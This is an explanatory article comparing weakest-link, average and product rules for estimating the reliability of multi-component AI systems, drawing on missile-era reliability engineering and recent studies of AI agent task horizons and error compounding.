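# Weakest-Link, Average and Product Scoring: How Reliable Is a System Built from Several AI Components?

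## What is being scored, and what are the three scoring rules?

A composed AI system is software in which several AI models and ordinary programs pass work to one another to complete a task. The people who build or buy such a system usually know something about its parts, such as the language model's benchmark result or the search engine's error rate, and want one score for the whole system. Some use the worst part's score, reasoning that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Others average the parts' scores. In reliability engineering, the study of how often and why things fail, the rule for a chain is to multiply the scores of its parts. By one account, the German engineers who arrived at this rule during the Second World War had first tried using the worst part and the average.

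Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant what her firm spent on travel last year, in euros. A retriever, a program that searches a document store for passages, finds the expense report. A language model extracts the total in dollars from the report and sends it to a currency converter (a "tool call"). The converter returns the amount in euros, and a formatter writes it into a spreadsheet cell. If the retriever fetches the report for the wrong year, the employee gets a wrong figure even when the model, the converter and the formatter all work correctly.

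Each of these four parts is a component, which is any part that takes an input and passes on an output. The complete task, from the typed question to the filled cell, is one demand. Reliability is the probability that a component or system handles a demand correctly, and failure probability is one minus reliability. A retriever that finds the right document for 95 questions in 100 has a reliability of 0.95 and a failure probability of 0.05.

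Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND Corporation paper, used nearly the same definition for missiles: the probability that a component or system performs its required function under operational conditions for a specified time. His example was a rocket motor whose thrust has to stay within certain limits during the flight. Narrowing those limits lowers the motor's reliability even if the motor itself is unchanged. A language model's reliability also depends on what is required of it, so a score of 0.95 on short factual questions is a poor guide to its reliability on hundred-page contracts. Component scores can be combined in one calculation only if they all refer to the kind of demand the system will face. For a later component, the relevant score is how often it succeeds when its input is correct.

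The two basic arrangements of components are series and parallel. A series system, such as the travel assistant, works only if every component works. A parallel system works if at least one component works. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, distinguishes them by whether the system can survive a single failure. Two retrievers that search separate copies of the archive would be in parallel if either result were enough and a later step could tell the good result from the bad one.

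Independence means that the failure of one component does not change the probability that another fails. It is easy to assume, but a shared dependency can remove it. *High-reliability Control Systems*, a textbook chapter on industrial instruments, describes two power supplies that feed the same equipment and draw on the same mains line. Either supply can carry the load if the other breaks, but both stop working if the line goes dead.

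### The rules applied to one chain

For components with reliabilities R₁, R₂, … Rₙ, the three rules are:

- Weakest-link score = the lowest of R₁, R₂, … Rₙ
- Average score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Product rule = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The weakest-link and average scores can be calculated for any collection of components. The product rule is narrower, since it gives the reliability of a series system with independent components.

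A chain of two components, a retriever at 0.95 and a language model at 0.80, has a weakest-link score of 0.80, an average score of 0.875 and a product score of 0.76. The product matches what users would experience. Out of 1,000 demands, the retriever handles 950 correctly, and the model handles 80 percent of those 950, which leaves 760 correct answers and 240 failures. The weakest-link score implies 200 failures, and the average implies 125, about half the true number.

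The 40 failures that the weakest-link score misses are the demands on which the retriever failed but the model would have answered correctly if given the right document (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The score leaves them out because it counts only the model's failures.

With two components the weakest-link error is small enough to shrug off. It grows with the length of the chain:

| Series chain of independent components | Weakest-link score | Average score | Product |
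|---|---|---|---|
| 2 components, at 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.76 |
| 3 components, each at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.343 |
| 50 components, each at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.605 |
| 300 components, each at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.049 |

The chain of three comes from a textbook footnote on the website Technocrazed, and the two long chains are Carhart's missiles. When all components are equally good, the weakest-link score and the average are the same, and only the product changes with the number of components. Carhart also worked backwards from a 5 percent failure rate, which the armed services accepted for aborted flights by piloted aircraft. If they tolerated the same rate for missiles, each component would need to be about 99 percent reliable in a missile of five components and about 99.9 percent reliable in a missile of fifty.

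People in computing still use the image of the weakest link. In the opening pages of a textbook, Parhami calls the dependability of computer systems "a weakest-link phenomenon", though he mentions redundancy as a remedy in the same sentence. According to APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities*, an application that depends on a series of hardware and software blocks is less available than its worst block, because the blocks' availabilities are multiplied together, and multiplying by a number no greater than one either lowers the result or leaves it unchanged.

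### The V-1 and Lusser's law

Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after the German engineer Robert Lusser. Its history begins with the V-1 flying bomb. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *Missile, Cruise, V-1 (Fi 103, FZG 76)*, the V-1 was the first operational cruise missile, and German forces launched more than 20,000 of them between June 1944 and March 1945, mostly at London and Antwerp.

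*A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) repeats a post-war report that the first ten missiles all failed, either exploding on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to provide high-quality parts and had paid close attention to detail. The engineers needed a way to reason about how good parts could make a bad machine.

Igor Bazovsky described the design team's reasoning in a 1961 book on reliability (pp. 275–276), which another textbook footnote on Technocrazed summarises. The team began with the principle that the system could be no more reliable than its least reliable component, which is correct for a chain. They then assumed that the missile would be exactly as reliable as that component. This was too optimistic, because missiles also failed through "stronger" components when the weaker ones survived, as in the 40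 missing failures of the two-component example.

After noticing that the stronger components mattered too, the engineers took the system's reliability to be the average of the component reliabilities, which did worse. The footnote calls this step "bizarre", and the arithmetic supports that description. The engineers had already found the lowest component reliability too high as an estimate, and an average is always at least as high as the lowest number in it. The average probably appealed to them because it takes every component into account, which they had faulted the weakest-link score for not doing. The mathematician Erich Pieruschka then helped them arrive at the product.

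The three stages may not have followed one another so neatly. Bazovsky published about sixteen years after the war, and the summary is second-hand. Kopp also describes the product law as replacing a "dysfunctional 'weak link' model", but he places the discovery in the testing of the V-2 ballistic rocket and does not mention averages.

Sources also differ on who Lusser was. Høyland and Rausand present him as a mathematician whom Wernher von Braun's missile group called in as a consultant, and Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment* describes both Lusser and Pieruschka as German mathematicians. But Reid Collins, a journalist who interviewed Lusser in the mid-1950s, describes him in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* as an aircraft designer who had worked for Messerschmitt and Heinkel, quarrelled with both, and engineered the V-1 himself. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering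 Handbook, Volume 1* describes him more vaguely as someone who worked on the V-1 testing programme at Peenemünde.

Collins's version is more credible on this point. He had met Lusser, and the National Air and Space Museum credits the V-1's airframe to the Fieseler company, which makes it less likely that the missile came from von Braun's group. If Collins is right, the law is named after a designer who had watched his own aircraft fail. It is harder to tell from these accounts how much of the formula was Lusser's and how much was Pieruschka's.

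Lusser went to the United States in 1948 and later headed the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, where von Braun was developing rockets. He told Collins that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong. He died in January 1969, a few months before the first crewed landing. If his estimate was too low, the error was in the reliabilities he multiplied or in the assumption that every one of those components had to work, not in the multiplication itself.

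### Estimating and repairing

People use a score both to estimate how often the system will work and to decide which component to repair first. A scoring rule can give bad estimates and still be fairly good for choosing repairs, and much of the disagreement about weakest-link scoring comes from confusing these two uses.

The repair use has a long history. According to *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977), a chapter in a volume from the standards body ASTM, earlier reliability engineers saw little sense in making some links of a chain much stronger than the others, and they tended to apply the same idea to the components of complex electronics.

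For the chain of 0.95 and 0.80, the advice to start with the weakest component is sound. Raising the model from 0.80 to 0.85 lifts the chain from 0.76 to about 0.81, while raising the retriever by the same amount, from 0.95 to 1.00, lifts it only to 0.80. The weakest-link score therefore identifies the right component to improve, even though it overstates how well this chain works. The average score doesn't help with this choice, because improving either component by 0.05 raises the average by 0.025.

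The advice still has limits. By the weakest-link score, perfecting the retriever would gain nothing, since the lowest score stays at 0.80, but the chain would work four percentage points more often. Ignoring such gains matters little in a short chain, but in a long one it can put the whole repair budget in the wrong place. If fifty components run in series, one at 0.95 and forty-nine at 0.99, the chain works about 58 percent of the time. Perfecting the weakest component brings that to 61 percent, while raising only the other forty-nine to 0.999 brings it to about 90 percent. Whether the second plan is better depends on what the two repairs cost, which none of the three rules takes into account.

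The two jobs also need different evidence. American engineers fired 68 captured V-2 rockets after the war, and 32 of the firings succeeded, so the system's reliability in those tests was 47 percent. Calculating that figure required no knowledge of the components, but repair required knowing what had gone wrong. Carhart reports that the engineers established the cause of only 6 of the 36 failures, and in 16 they knew only the general area of the fault. He wanted statistical records of which components failed and why, so that engineers could fix defects in order of importance rather than in the order they were found. Similarly, a team that runs its AI assistant on a thousand test questions can count the wrong answers, but it can't tell whether to replace the retriever or the model without a record of what each component received and returned.

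### The arrangement of the components

Everything so far has concerned chains. Carhart called his missile a chain because a failure of almost any component would fail the missile, and he contrasted it with a piloted aircraft, which has standby components and a copilot. He then calculated how a standby would help a missile whose guidance system has a reliability of 75 percent, meaning that it fails one time in four. If a second guidance system takes over when the first fails, the missile is lost only when both fail, which happens one time in sixteen. The reliability of the pair is therefore about 94 percent, provided that the switch between them is reliable. If the missile needed both guidance systems to work, the same two units would give 56 percent. The weakest-link and average scores are 75 percent in both cases, which is too high for the chain and too low for the pair with a standby.

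A list of parts does not show whether they work in series or in parallel. Kopp describes the P-38, an American twin-engine fighter of 1944, which had electrical propeller controls and a generator on only one engine. A pilot who lost that engine could fly on the other until the battery ran down. Then the dead engine's propeller, which he had turned edge-on to the wind, swung back and began to windmill, and the aircraft crashed. Any flight that outlasted the battery therefore depended on the engine with the generator, as if that engine were in series with the rest of the aircraft. Pilots died before engineers fitted a generator to each engine. Each component of the travel assistant needs the same check: if it fails on a demand, does the whole system fail, or can something else still produce the right answer?

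## Why is a series chain never more reliable than its weakest component?

A series system fails on a demand whenever any of its components fails, so it can't succeed more often than its weakest component. Suppose an assistant with five components in series receives 1,000 demands and its weakest component fails on 200 of them. The assistant fails on those 200 too. The other four components may add failures but can't undo any of the 200, so the assistant handles at most 800 demands correctly.

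In symbols the argument takes one line. Let Eᵢ be the event that component i works on a demand, meaning that it would turn a correct input into a correct output, and let Rᵢ be the probability of Eᵢ. The system works when E₁, E₂, … Eₙ all occur. Since Eᵢ occurs on every demand on which they all occur,

P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) ≤ P(Eᵢ) = Rᵢ

A series system's reliability is at most Rᵢ for every component, including the one with the lowest Rᵢ, so it is at most the weakest-link score. The proof doesn't depend on the components failing independently, so the limit holds even if they share a supplier, a server or a blind spot. The limit can fail only if the system isn't really in series, for example because a later component sometimes repairs an earlier one's mistake.

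The weakest-link score is usually wrong as an estimate of a series system's reliability, because the worst component changes from one demand to the next. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives each component the value 1 if it functions and 0 if it has failed, and multiplies the values to get the state of a series system. A product of ones and zeros equals the lowest of them, so on a single demand the system does exactly as well as its worst component. That may be the retriever on one question and the currency converter on another, but the weakest-link score uses the reliability of only one component.

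### How far below its weakest component a chain can fall

Suppose the assistant's weakest component works on 80 percent of demands and the other four each work on 99 percent. In 1,000 demands, the weakest component fails on 200 and each of the others fails on 10. The chain does worst if no two components fail on the same demand, because each failure then spoils a different demand. That makes 200 + 40 = 240 failed demands, so the chain's reliability can't be lower than 0.76.

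In general, a system in series can't fail on more demands than its components' failures added together. With qᵢ = 1 − Rᵢ as the failure probability of component i, the two limits are:

max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)) ≤ system reliability ≤ min(R₁, R₂, … Rₙ)

The lower limit is zero for chains whose components' failure probabilities add up to more than one. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, although they are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. The component scores alone are not enough to narrow the bounds, because each limit is attained under some pattern of failures.

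The product rule gives a number between the two limits. For two components with failure probabilities a and b, the product is (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab. The lower limit is 1 − a − b, and the extra ab is the share of demands on which two independent components fail together. For the chain of five, the product is 0.768, or about 232 failures in 1,000 demands, compared with 240 at the lower limit. When failures are rare, the overlap is tiny and the product almost equals the lower limit. For example, twenty components at 0.999 have a product of 0.9802 and a lower limit of 0.98. Engineers therefore often just add the failure probabilities, which they call the rare-event approximation.

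The average score of the chain of five is 0.952, which is higher than the chain's reliability can be. A chain that reliable would fail 48 times in 1,000 demands, but the weakest component alone fails 200 times. The average is therefore too high however the components' failures depend on one another, and this is true of every series chain whose components differ in reliability.

If the components are all equally good, the average falls back inside the range, but only at the very top of it. A chain of twenty components of 0.98 is an example:

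| Series chain | Average score | Weakest-link score (upper limit) | Product | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 components at 0.99 and 1 at 0.80 | 0.952 | 0.80 | 0.768 | 0.76 |
| 20 components at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.668 | 0.60 |

If the components are independent, the second chain is ten percentage points less reliable than the first, even though its weakest-link score, which doesn't account for length, is much higher.

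The same thing happens when engineers measure reliability as a lifetime. In Lundteigen's example, a device with a constant failure rate has a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. Two such devices in series have a mean time to failure of 5,000 hours. Scoring the pair by its weakest member would give 10,000 hours, twice the correct figure.

The Fréchet bounds also show how wrong the weakest-link score can be. The largest possible error is the gap between the upper and lower limits, which equals the sum of the failure probabilities of all the components except the weakest (or somewhat less, if the lower limit is cut off at zero). For the chain of five this is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and for the chain of twenty it is 19 × 0.02 = 0.38. If the sum is small enough for a team to ignore, the weakest-link score is a fair estimate, however the components' failures depend on each other. This is the case for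 a system with one poor component and a few excellent ones, but not for a long chain of merely good components.

### Averages inside the product rule

A more careful way to use an average is to put it into the product rule in place of each component's own score. A chain of five components with an average reliability of 0.952 would then score 0.952⁵, or 0.782. This takes the length of the chain into account and is much closer than 0.952 to the true product of 0.768, but it is still too high. The error is always an overestimate.

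The reason is easiest to see with two components. Call their average m, and suppose one is better than the average by d and the other worse by d. Their product is (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d², which is lower than m² unless d is zero. In a longer chain, one can take any two unequal components and replace both by their average. The sum stays the same and the product rises. Repeating this brings all the components ever closer to the average, and the product goes up at each step, so the real chain can never beat the averaged one. Mathematicians know this as the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means:

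((R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n)ⁿ ≥ R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

The error from using the average reliability grows with the difference between the components. The retriever at 0.95 and the model at 0.80 have a mean m of 0.875, and each differs from it by d = 0.075. Squaring the mean gives 0.766, which is only d², or about 0.006, higher than the actual product of 0.760.

Predicting a series chain's reliability from the average reliability of its components can give a figure that is much too high. Todinov (2023), in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, gives an example in which engineers observe 900 valves of one type and find that 639 open on command, an average reliability of 0.71. A pipeline has three such valves and all must open, so the engineers predict a reliability of 0.71³, or 0.36. But the valves came in equal numbers from three manufacturing centres, whose valves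 have reliabilities of 0.96, 0.86 and 0.31. A pipeline with one valve from each centre works only 26 percent of the time, so the prediction is nearly 40 percent too high. The weakest-link score of 0.31 would have been closer. When the centres' reliabilities were more similar, at 0.77, 0.70 and 0.66, the prediction was right to within about one percentage point.

He then tried other arrangements, still with independent components. For components in parallel, the error reverses and the average overestimates the probability of failure. In his example, the predicted probability is 0.36 and the true one is 0.26. When he put three pairs in series, with both members of a pair from the same source, the average again overestimated it, at 0.77 against a true 0.51. For parallel branches that each contain a mixture of sources, he found errors in both directions in simulations. An engineer who works from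 averages therefore can't correct for the error without knowing the arrangement.

Todinov's conclusion that predicting from averages is "fundamentally flawed" is too sweeping, because his series result depends on how the valves are chosen. He assumes one from each centre, in which case the 0.36 predicted from the average is too high. If a fitter picks three valves at random from a large mixed stock, each has a 0.71 chance of opening regardless of the other two, and 0.36 is correct. If all three come from one box, and nobody knows which centre filled it, 0.36 is too low. The right figure is then the average of 0.96³, 0.86³ and 0.31³, which is 0.52.

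Todinov's assumption fits many AI systems quite well. Suppose a language model scores 0.71 on a benchmark with equal numbers of extraction, classification and arithmetic questions, and a developer builds a chain that calls the model once for each kind of task. Each call is like a valve from a different centre. If the model scores 0.96 on extraction but 0.31 on arithmetic, cubing the benchmark score will give her the wrong reliability for the chain, as it did for the pipeline engineers. She needs the model's score on each task separately.

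### When the same demands defeat several components

The box of valves from a single centre did better than the product rule predicted because its valves tended to be good or bad together. This kind of dependence, where one component's failure makes another's more likely, helps a series chain, although reliability engineers usually see it as a problem because it makes backups less effective.

If the retriever's reliability is 0.95 and the model's is 0.80, then in 1,000 demands the retriever fails on 50 and the model on 200. If their failures are independent, both fail on 10 of the same demands, so the chain fails on 240. If vaguely worded questions cause both to fail more often on the same demands, and that overlap grows to 30, the chain fails on only 220. Its reliability rises from 0.76 to 0.78 because more of the failures overlap, even though neither component has improved.

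Lindley and Singpurwalla, in *Multivariate Distributions for the Life Lengths of Components of a System*, argued that engineers are often not justified in assuming independence, because a system's components share an environment, and a harsh one wears them all out early. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a harsh environment is a hard demand. Suppose that in the chain of twenty components, nine demands in ten are easy and each component handles 99.5 percent of those, while one demand in ten is hard and each component handles only 84.5 percent. Each component still has an overall reliability of 0.98. Even if the components are independent within each group of demands, the chain works 82 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent if they were independent across all demands. On hard demands, however, the chain works only about 3 percent of the time.

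For two components, the chain's reliability is the product of their reliabilities plus the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to work on the same demands. With three or more, checking the components in pairs is not enough to determine the chain's reliability. For example, three components might face four equally common kinds of demand. On three of the kinds exactly two components work, a different pair each time, and on the fourth none works. Each component works on half of all demands, and any two both work on a quarter, just as independent components would. The product rule predicts that all three will work on one demand in eight, but in fact all three never work on the same demand.

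Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, found a condition that rules out such cases. They call the variables T₁, T₂, … Tₙ associated if

Cov[F(T), G(T)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when one of the variables increases. For components that either work (1) or fail (0), F and G can be any two measures of performance that never get worse when a failed component starts working. Take F to be the state of component 1, and let G be 1 if all the other components work and 0 otherwise. Because their covariance is not negative,

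P(all n work) ≥ R₁ × P(components 2 to n all work)

Any subset of associated components is also associated, so the same step applies to component 2 and the rest, and so on down the chain. The chain's reliability is therefore at least R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. For associated components, this product replaces the Fréchet lower limit, and the true reliability lies between the product and the weakest-link score. An engineer who uses the product won't overestimate the chain's reliability.

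*Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) lists operations that preserve association, and these cover the case of shared difficulty, where each component's success depends on how easy the demand is and on some luck of its own. The components are then associated if an easier demand never makes any of them more likely to fail. That condition is plausible for many chains but not guaranteed. A long, detailed question might be easier for the retriever, which has more words to search for, but harder for the model, which has more conditions to satisfy. The components would then fail on different demands, and the chain's reliability could drop below the product. The lower limit is only 0.8 percentage points below the product for the chain of five, but nearly seven points below it for the chain of twenty.

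At the other end of the range, the weakest-link score is exactly right when the other components fail only on demands where the weakest component also fails. PTC's *Product Rule*, a support page from an engineering-software company, gives the simplest case, in which two equally strong items carry the same load. A load that breaks one breaks the other, so the pair is as reliable as a single item. In the chain of five, all 40 failures of the better components would have to fall among the 200 demands that the weakest one gets wrong. That is conceivable if some demands are hard for every component. In the chain of twenty equal components, all twenty would have to fail on the same 20 demands in 1,000 and on no others. Even with twenty calls to the same model, that is unlikely if the calls do different jobs. The weakest-link score is therefore least believable in long chains of similar components,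 where it is also furthest above the product score.

A team can avoid guessing about dependence by testing each component only on the demands that all the earlier ones handled correctly. The model's score of 0.80 comes from testing it on all 1,000 demands, with someone supplying the right document each time. Suppose the team instead tests it only on the 950 demands that the retriever handled correctly. If 30 of the model's failures coincide with the retriever's, the model gets 780 of the 950 right, a score of about 0.821. Multiplying 0.95 by 780/950 gives exactly 0.78. This method works for any chain and any dependence, but the scores apply only to that particular chain. Replacing the retriever changes which demands reach the model with a correct document, so it may change the model's score even if the model stays the same.

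### Which component to improve

The weakest-link score is at its best as a guide to repairs, and the product rule explains why. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, describes a measure that the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969: the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes and the others stay the same. In a series chain of independent components, this is the product of all the other reliabilities, or

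Birnbaum importance of component i = system reliability / Rᵢ

Since every component has the same numerator, the one with the lowest Rᵢ has the highest importance. The measure also equals the probability that component i is critical, meaning that the system works if i works and fails if i fails. In a chain, component i is critical exactly when all the others work. The weakest component is critical most often because the remaining components are the most reliable ones.

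In the chain of five, the weakest component has an importance of 0.768 / 0.80 = 0.96, and each of the others has an importance of 0.768 / 0.99 = 0.78. Raising the weakest from 0.80 to 0.90 therefore adds 0.10 × 0.96 = 0.096 to the chain's reliability. Raising one of the others from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.01 × 0.78 = 0.008, about a twelfth as much.

Most of that difference comes from the room for improvement. Raising the weakest component by one point improves the system's reliability by only about a quarter more than raising one of the others by a point, but the weakest has 20 points left to gain and the others have one each. Rausand defines a separate measure, the improvement potential, as the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the component's failure probability. It is 0.19 for the weakest component and 0.008 for each of the others. Perfecting all four of the others would add about 0.03 to the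 system's reliability, as would raising the weakest from 0.80 to just over 0.83.

Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates and then spending most of the effort on getting good data for the components with high importance. In a short chain of decent components, the importances are nearly equal, so nearly all of the components need good data. If the four components thought to work 99 percent of the time actually work 97 percent of the time, the chain's reliability is 0.708 instead of 0.768. A team that tracks only the weakest component's score has no reason to check the other four, because that score is 0.80 either way.

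Rausand adds that Birnbaum's definition requires independent components. In the extreme case of dependence, the four better components fail only on demands where the weakest one also fails, so perfecting them adds nothing to the system's reliability. Repairing half of the weakest component's 200 failures could add between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on how many of the repaired demands another component would have failed anyway. The advice also applies only to series systems. In a parallel pair, Birnbaum's measure is higher for the more reliable component.

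Even in a plain chain, cost can change which component is best to improve first. PTC gives the example of an engine in which slightly improving a turbine blade requires an expensive redesign, while a better O-ring is cheap. PTC also notes that improvements usually cost less early in a component's development, when its reliability is low, than later. This often favours improving the weakest component, but not if it is weak because its task is hard and the cheap improvements have already been made.

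Improvements should be compared by how much reliability they add per unit of work. In the chain of five, improving the weakest component stops being the better choice once a percentage point of improvement takes about 1.24 times (0.99/0.80) as much work there as elsewhere. Suppose an engineer needs 60 working days to raise the weakest component from 0.80 to 0.90, and two days to remove the last faults from one of the others. The long job adds 0.0016 per day to the chain's reliability and the short one adds 0.0039, so she should do the short job first. But there are only four such short jobs, and together they would take eight days and bring the chain to 0.80, after which any further improvement has to come from the weakest component.

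## Do chains of AI components behave like series systems?

People often apply the product rule to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, the rule gives it about a 60 percent chance of getting ten steps right (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599) and about a 36 percent chance of getting twenty right. This calculation treats the steps as components in series. It assumes that the task needs every step, that errors are never corrected later, that the error rate is the same at every step, and that the steps fail independently. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI agents. Some departures from them raise the ten-step success rate above 60 percent, and others lower it.

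The same arithmetic can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from these assumptions and work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level s. If p is the accuracy of one step, the number is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p at 0.95, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at step 14. With p at 0.99 this happens at step 69, and with p at 0.999 at step 693. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent is a small gain on a benchmark, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Small errors in estimating p also change the result considerably. If each step is 93 percent accurate instead of 95, ten steps succeed 48 percent of the time instead of 60.

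### Is the failure rate constant?

The research organisation METR tests AI agents on software and research tasks whose length it measures by how long skilled people need for them. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half of the time. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it completes four tasks in five. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success on a task of t minutes is then

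2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. The formula is the one for radioactive decay, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life.

This model is the product rule applied to steps of any size. A 60-minute task has the same chance of success as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. By the same calculation, the 99 percent horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50 percent horizon.

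Ord compared curves of this kind with METR's results for six agents and found that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, which have one more adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of 6 percent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent.

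METR's estimates for later agents lie further from the predicted ratio:

| | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

Ord considered the first gap to be within the noise, but the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is much larger. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, that agent should fail on about 6 percent of 27-minute tasks, but METR estimates that it fails on 20 percent.

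In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, whose parameter k equals one if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls during a task. He found k below one for every agent, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k close to the human value, which would have explained the wide gap between its horizons. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to that of the other agents, and Ord wrote that this puzzled him.

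A mix of hard and easy tasks can also produce a low ratio, even if the failure rate doesn't fall during any task. Suppose a test suite has equal numbers of hard and easy tasks at every length, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and sixteen hours on the easy ones. Each task then follows Ord's original model exactly, with a constant failure rate. On 40-minute tasks the agent succeeds at 63 percent of the hard ones and 97 percent of the easy ones, or 80 percent overall. On three-hour tasks it succeeds at 13 percent of the hard ones and 88 percent of the easy ones, or 50 percent overall. The ratio of the two horizons is therefore 0.22. The overall success curve drops quickly at first because the agent fails more and more of the hard tasks as they get longer. By three hours it already fails most of them, so the curve flattens.

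Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves can't exclude it. METR fits each agent's results with the curve

success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. At 80 percent success, (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the ratio between the 80 and 50 percent horizons is 4^(−1/β). The ratio is therefore the slope of the fitted curve in another form. A β of 1 gives 0.25, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. Zhao shows that for any β up to 1, a suitable mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. So does a mixture of tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent proceeds. The low ratios in the table are compatible with all of these explanations.

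The ratio also depends on METR's choice of curve. No single half-life produces a curve of METR's shape, so even an agent that followed Ord's model perfectly might not get exactly 0.32 from METR's fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI models, while METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes is near the top of this range, where a small change in the estimated success rate can change the horizon a lot. The choice of curve matters even more for stricter requirements. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as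 long.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. Because this is true of each task, it is also true on average across a mixture of tasks with different failure rates. If the rate falls during a task, the long run succeeds more often than the two short runs both do, and if the rate rises, it succeeds less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older release, the data pointed to a rising rate.

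That second result is weaker than it looks. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten of the most capable models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that difficulty varies equally among tasks of every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the result would look the same as if the failure rate rose within each task.

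A constant failure rate is still a reasonable first guess for a single kind of task, but a poor one for a mixed workload. A team that estimates its agent's half-life from long tasks will probably underestimate how often the agent fails on short ones.

### Shared difficulty

Variation in task difficulty also breaks the independence assumption and, as in the chain of twenty components, raises the chance of success. An agent whose steps are 99 percent accurate on half of its tasks and 91 percent accurate on the other half completes ten steps 65 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if its steps were 95 percent accurate on every task.

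METR's data suggest that demands do differ this much or more. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI model attempted the same task several times. If a task's difficulty depended only on how long it takes a human, and the runs were independent, the runs should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60 percent of the sets. The actual figure was 83 percent. This evidence is indirect because the runs repeat whole tasks, not steps within a task, but whatever makes a model fail the same task every time is likely to affect more than one of the task's steps.

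Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, check whether an agent's runs are independent by comparing how often it succeeds in all of k runs with the k-th power of its single-run success rate. If the first figure is well above the second, the runs are not independent, and multiplying their success rates underestimates how often all k succeed.

### Errors that lead to more errors

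Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that only its length could make it hard. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families on this task, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, the chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

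The accuracy of individual turns had fallen as the run went on. The researchers thought this might be because the input was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the record of earlier turns with errors planted at chosen rates. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another one.

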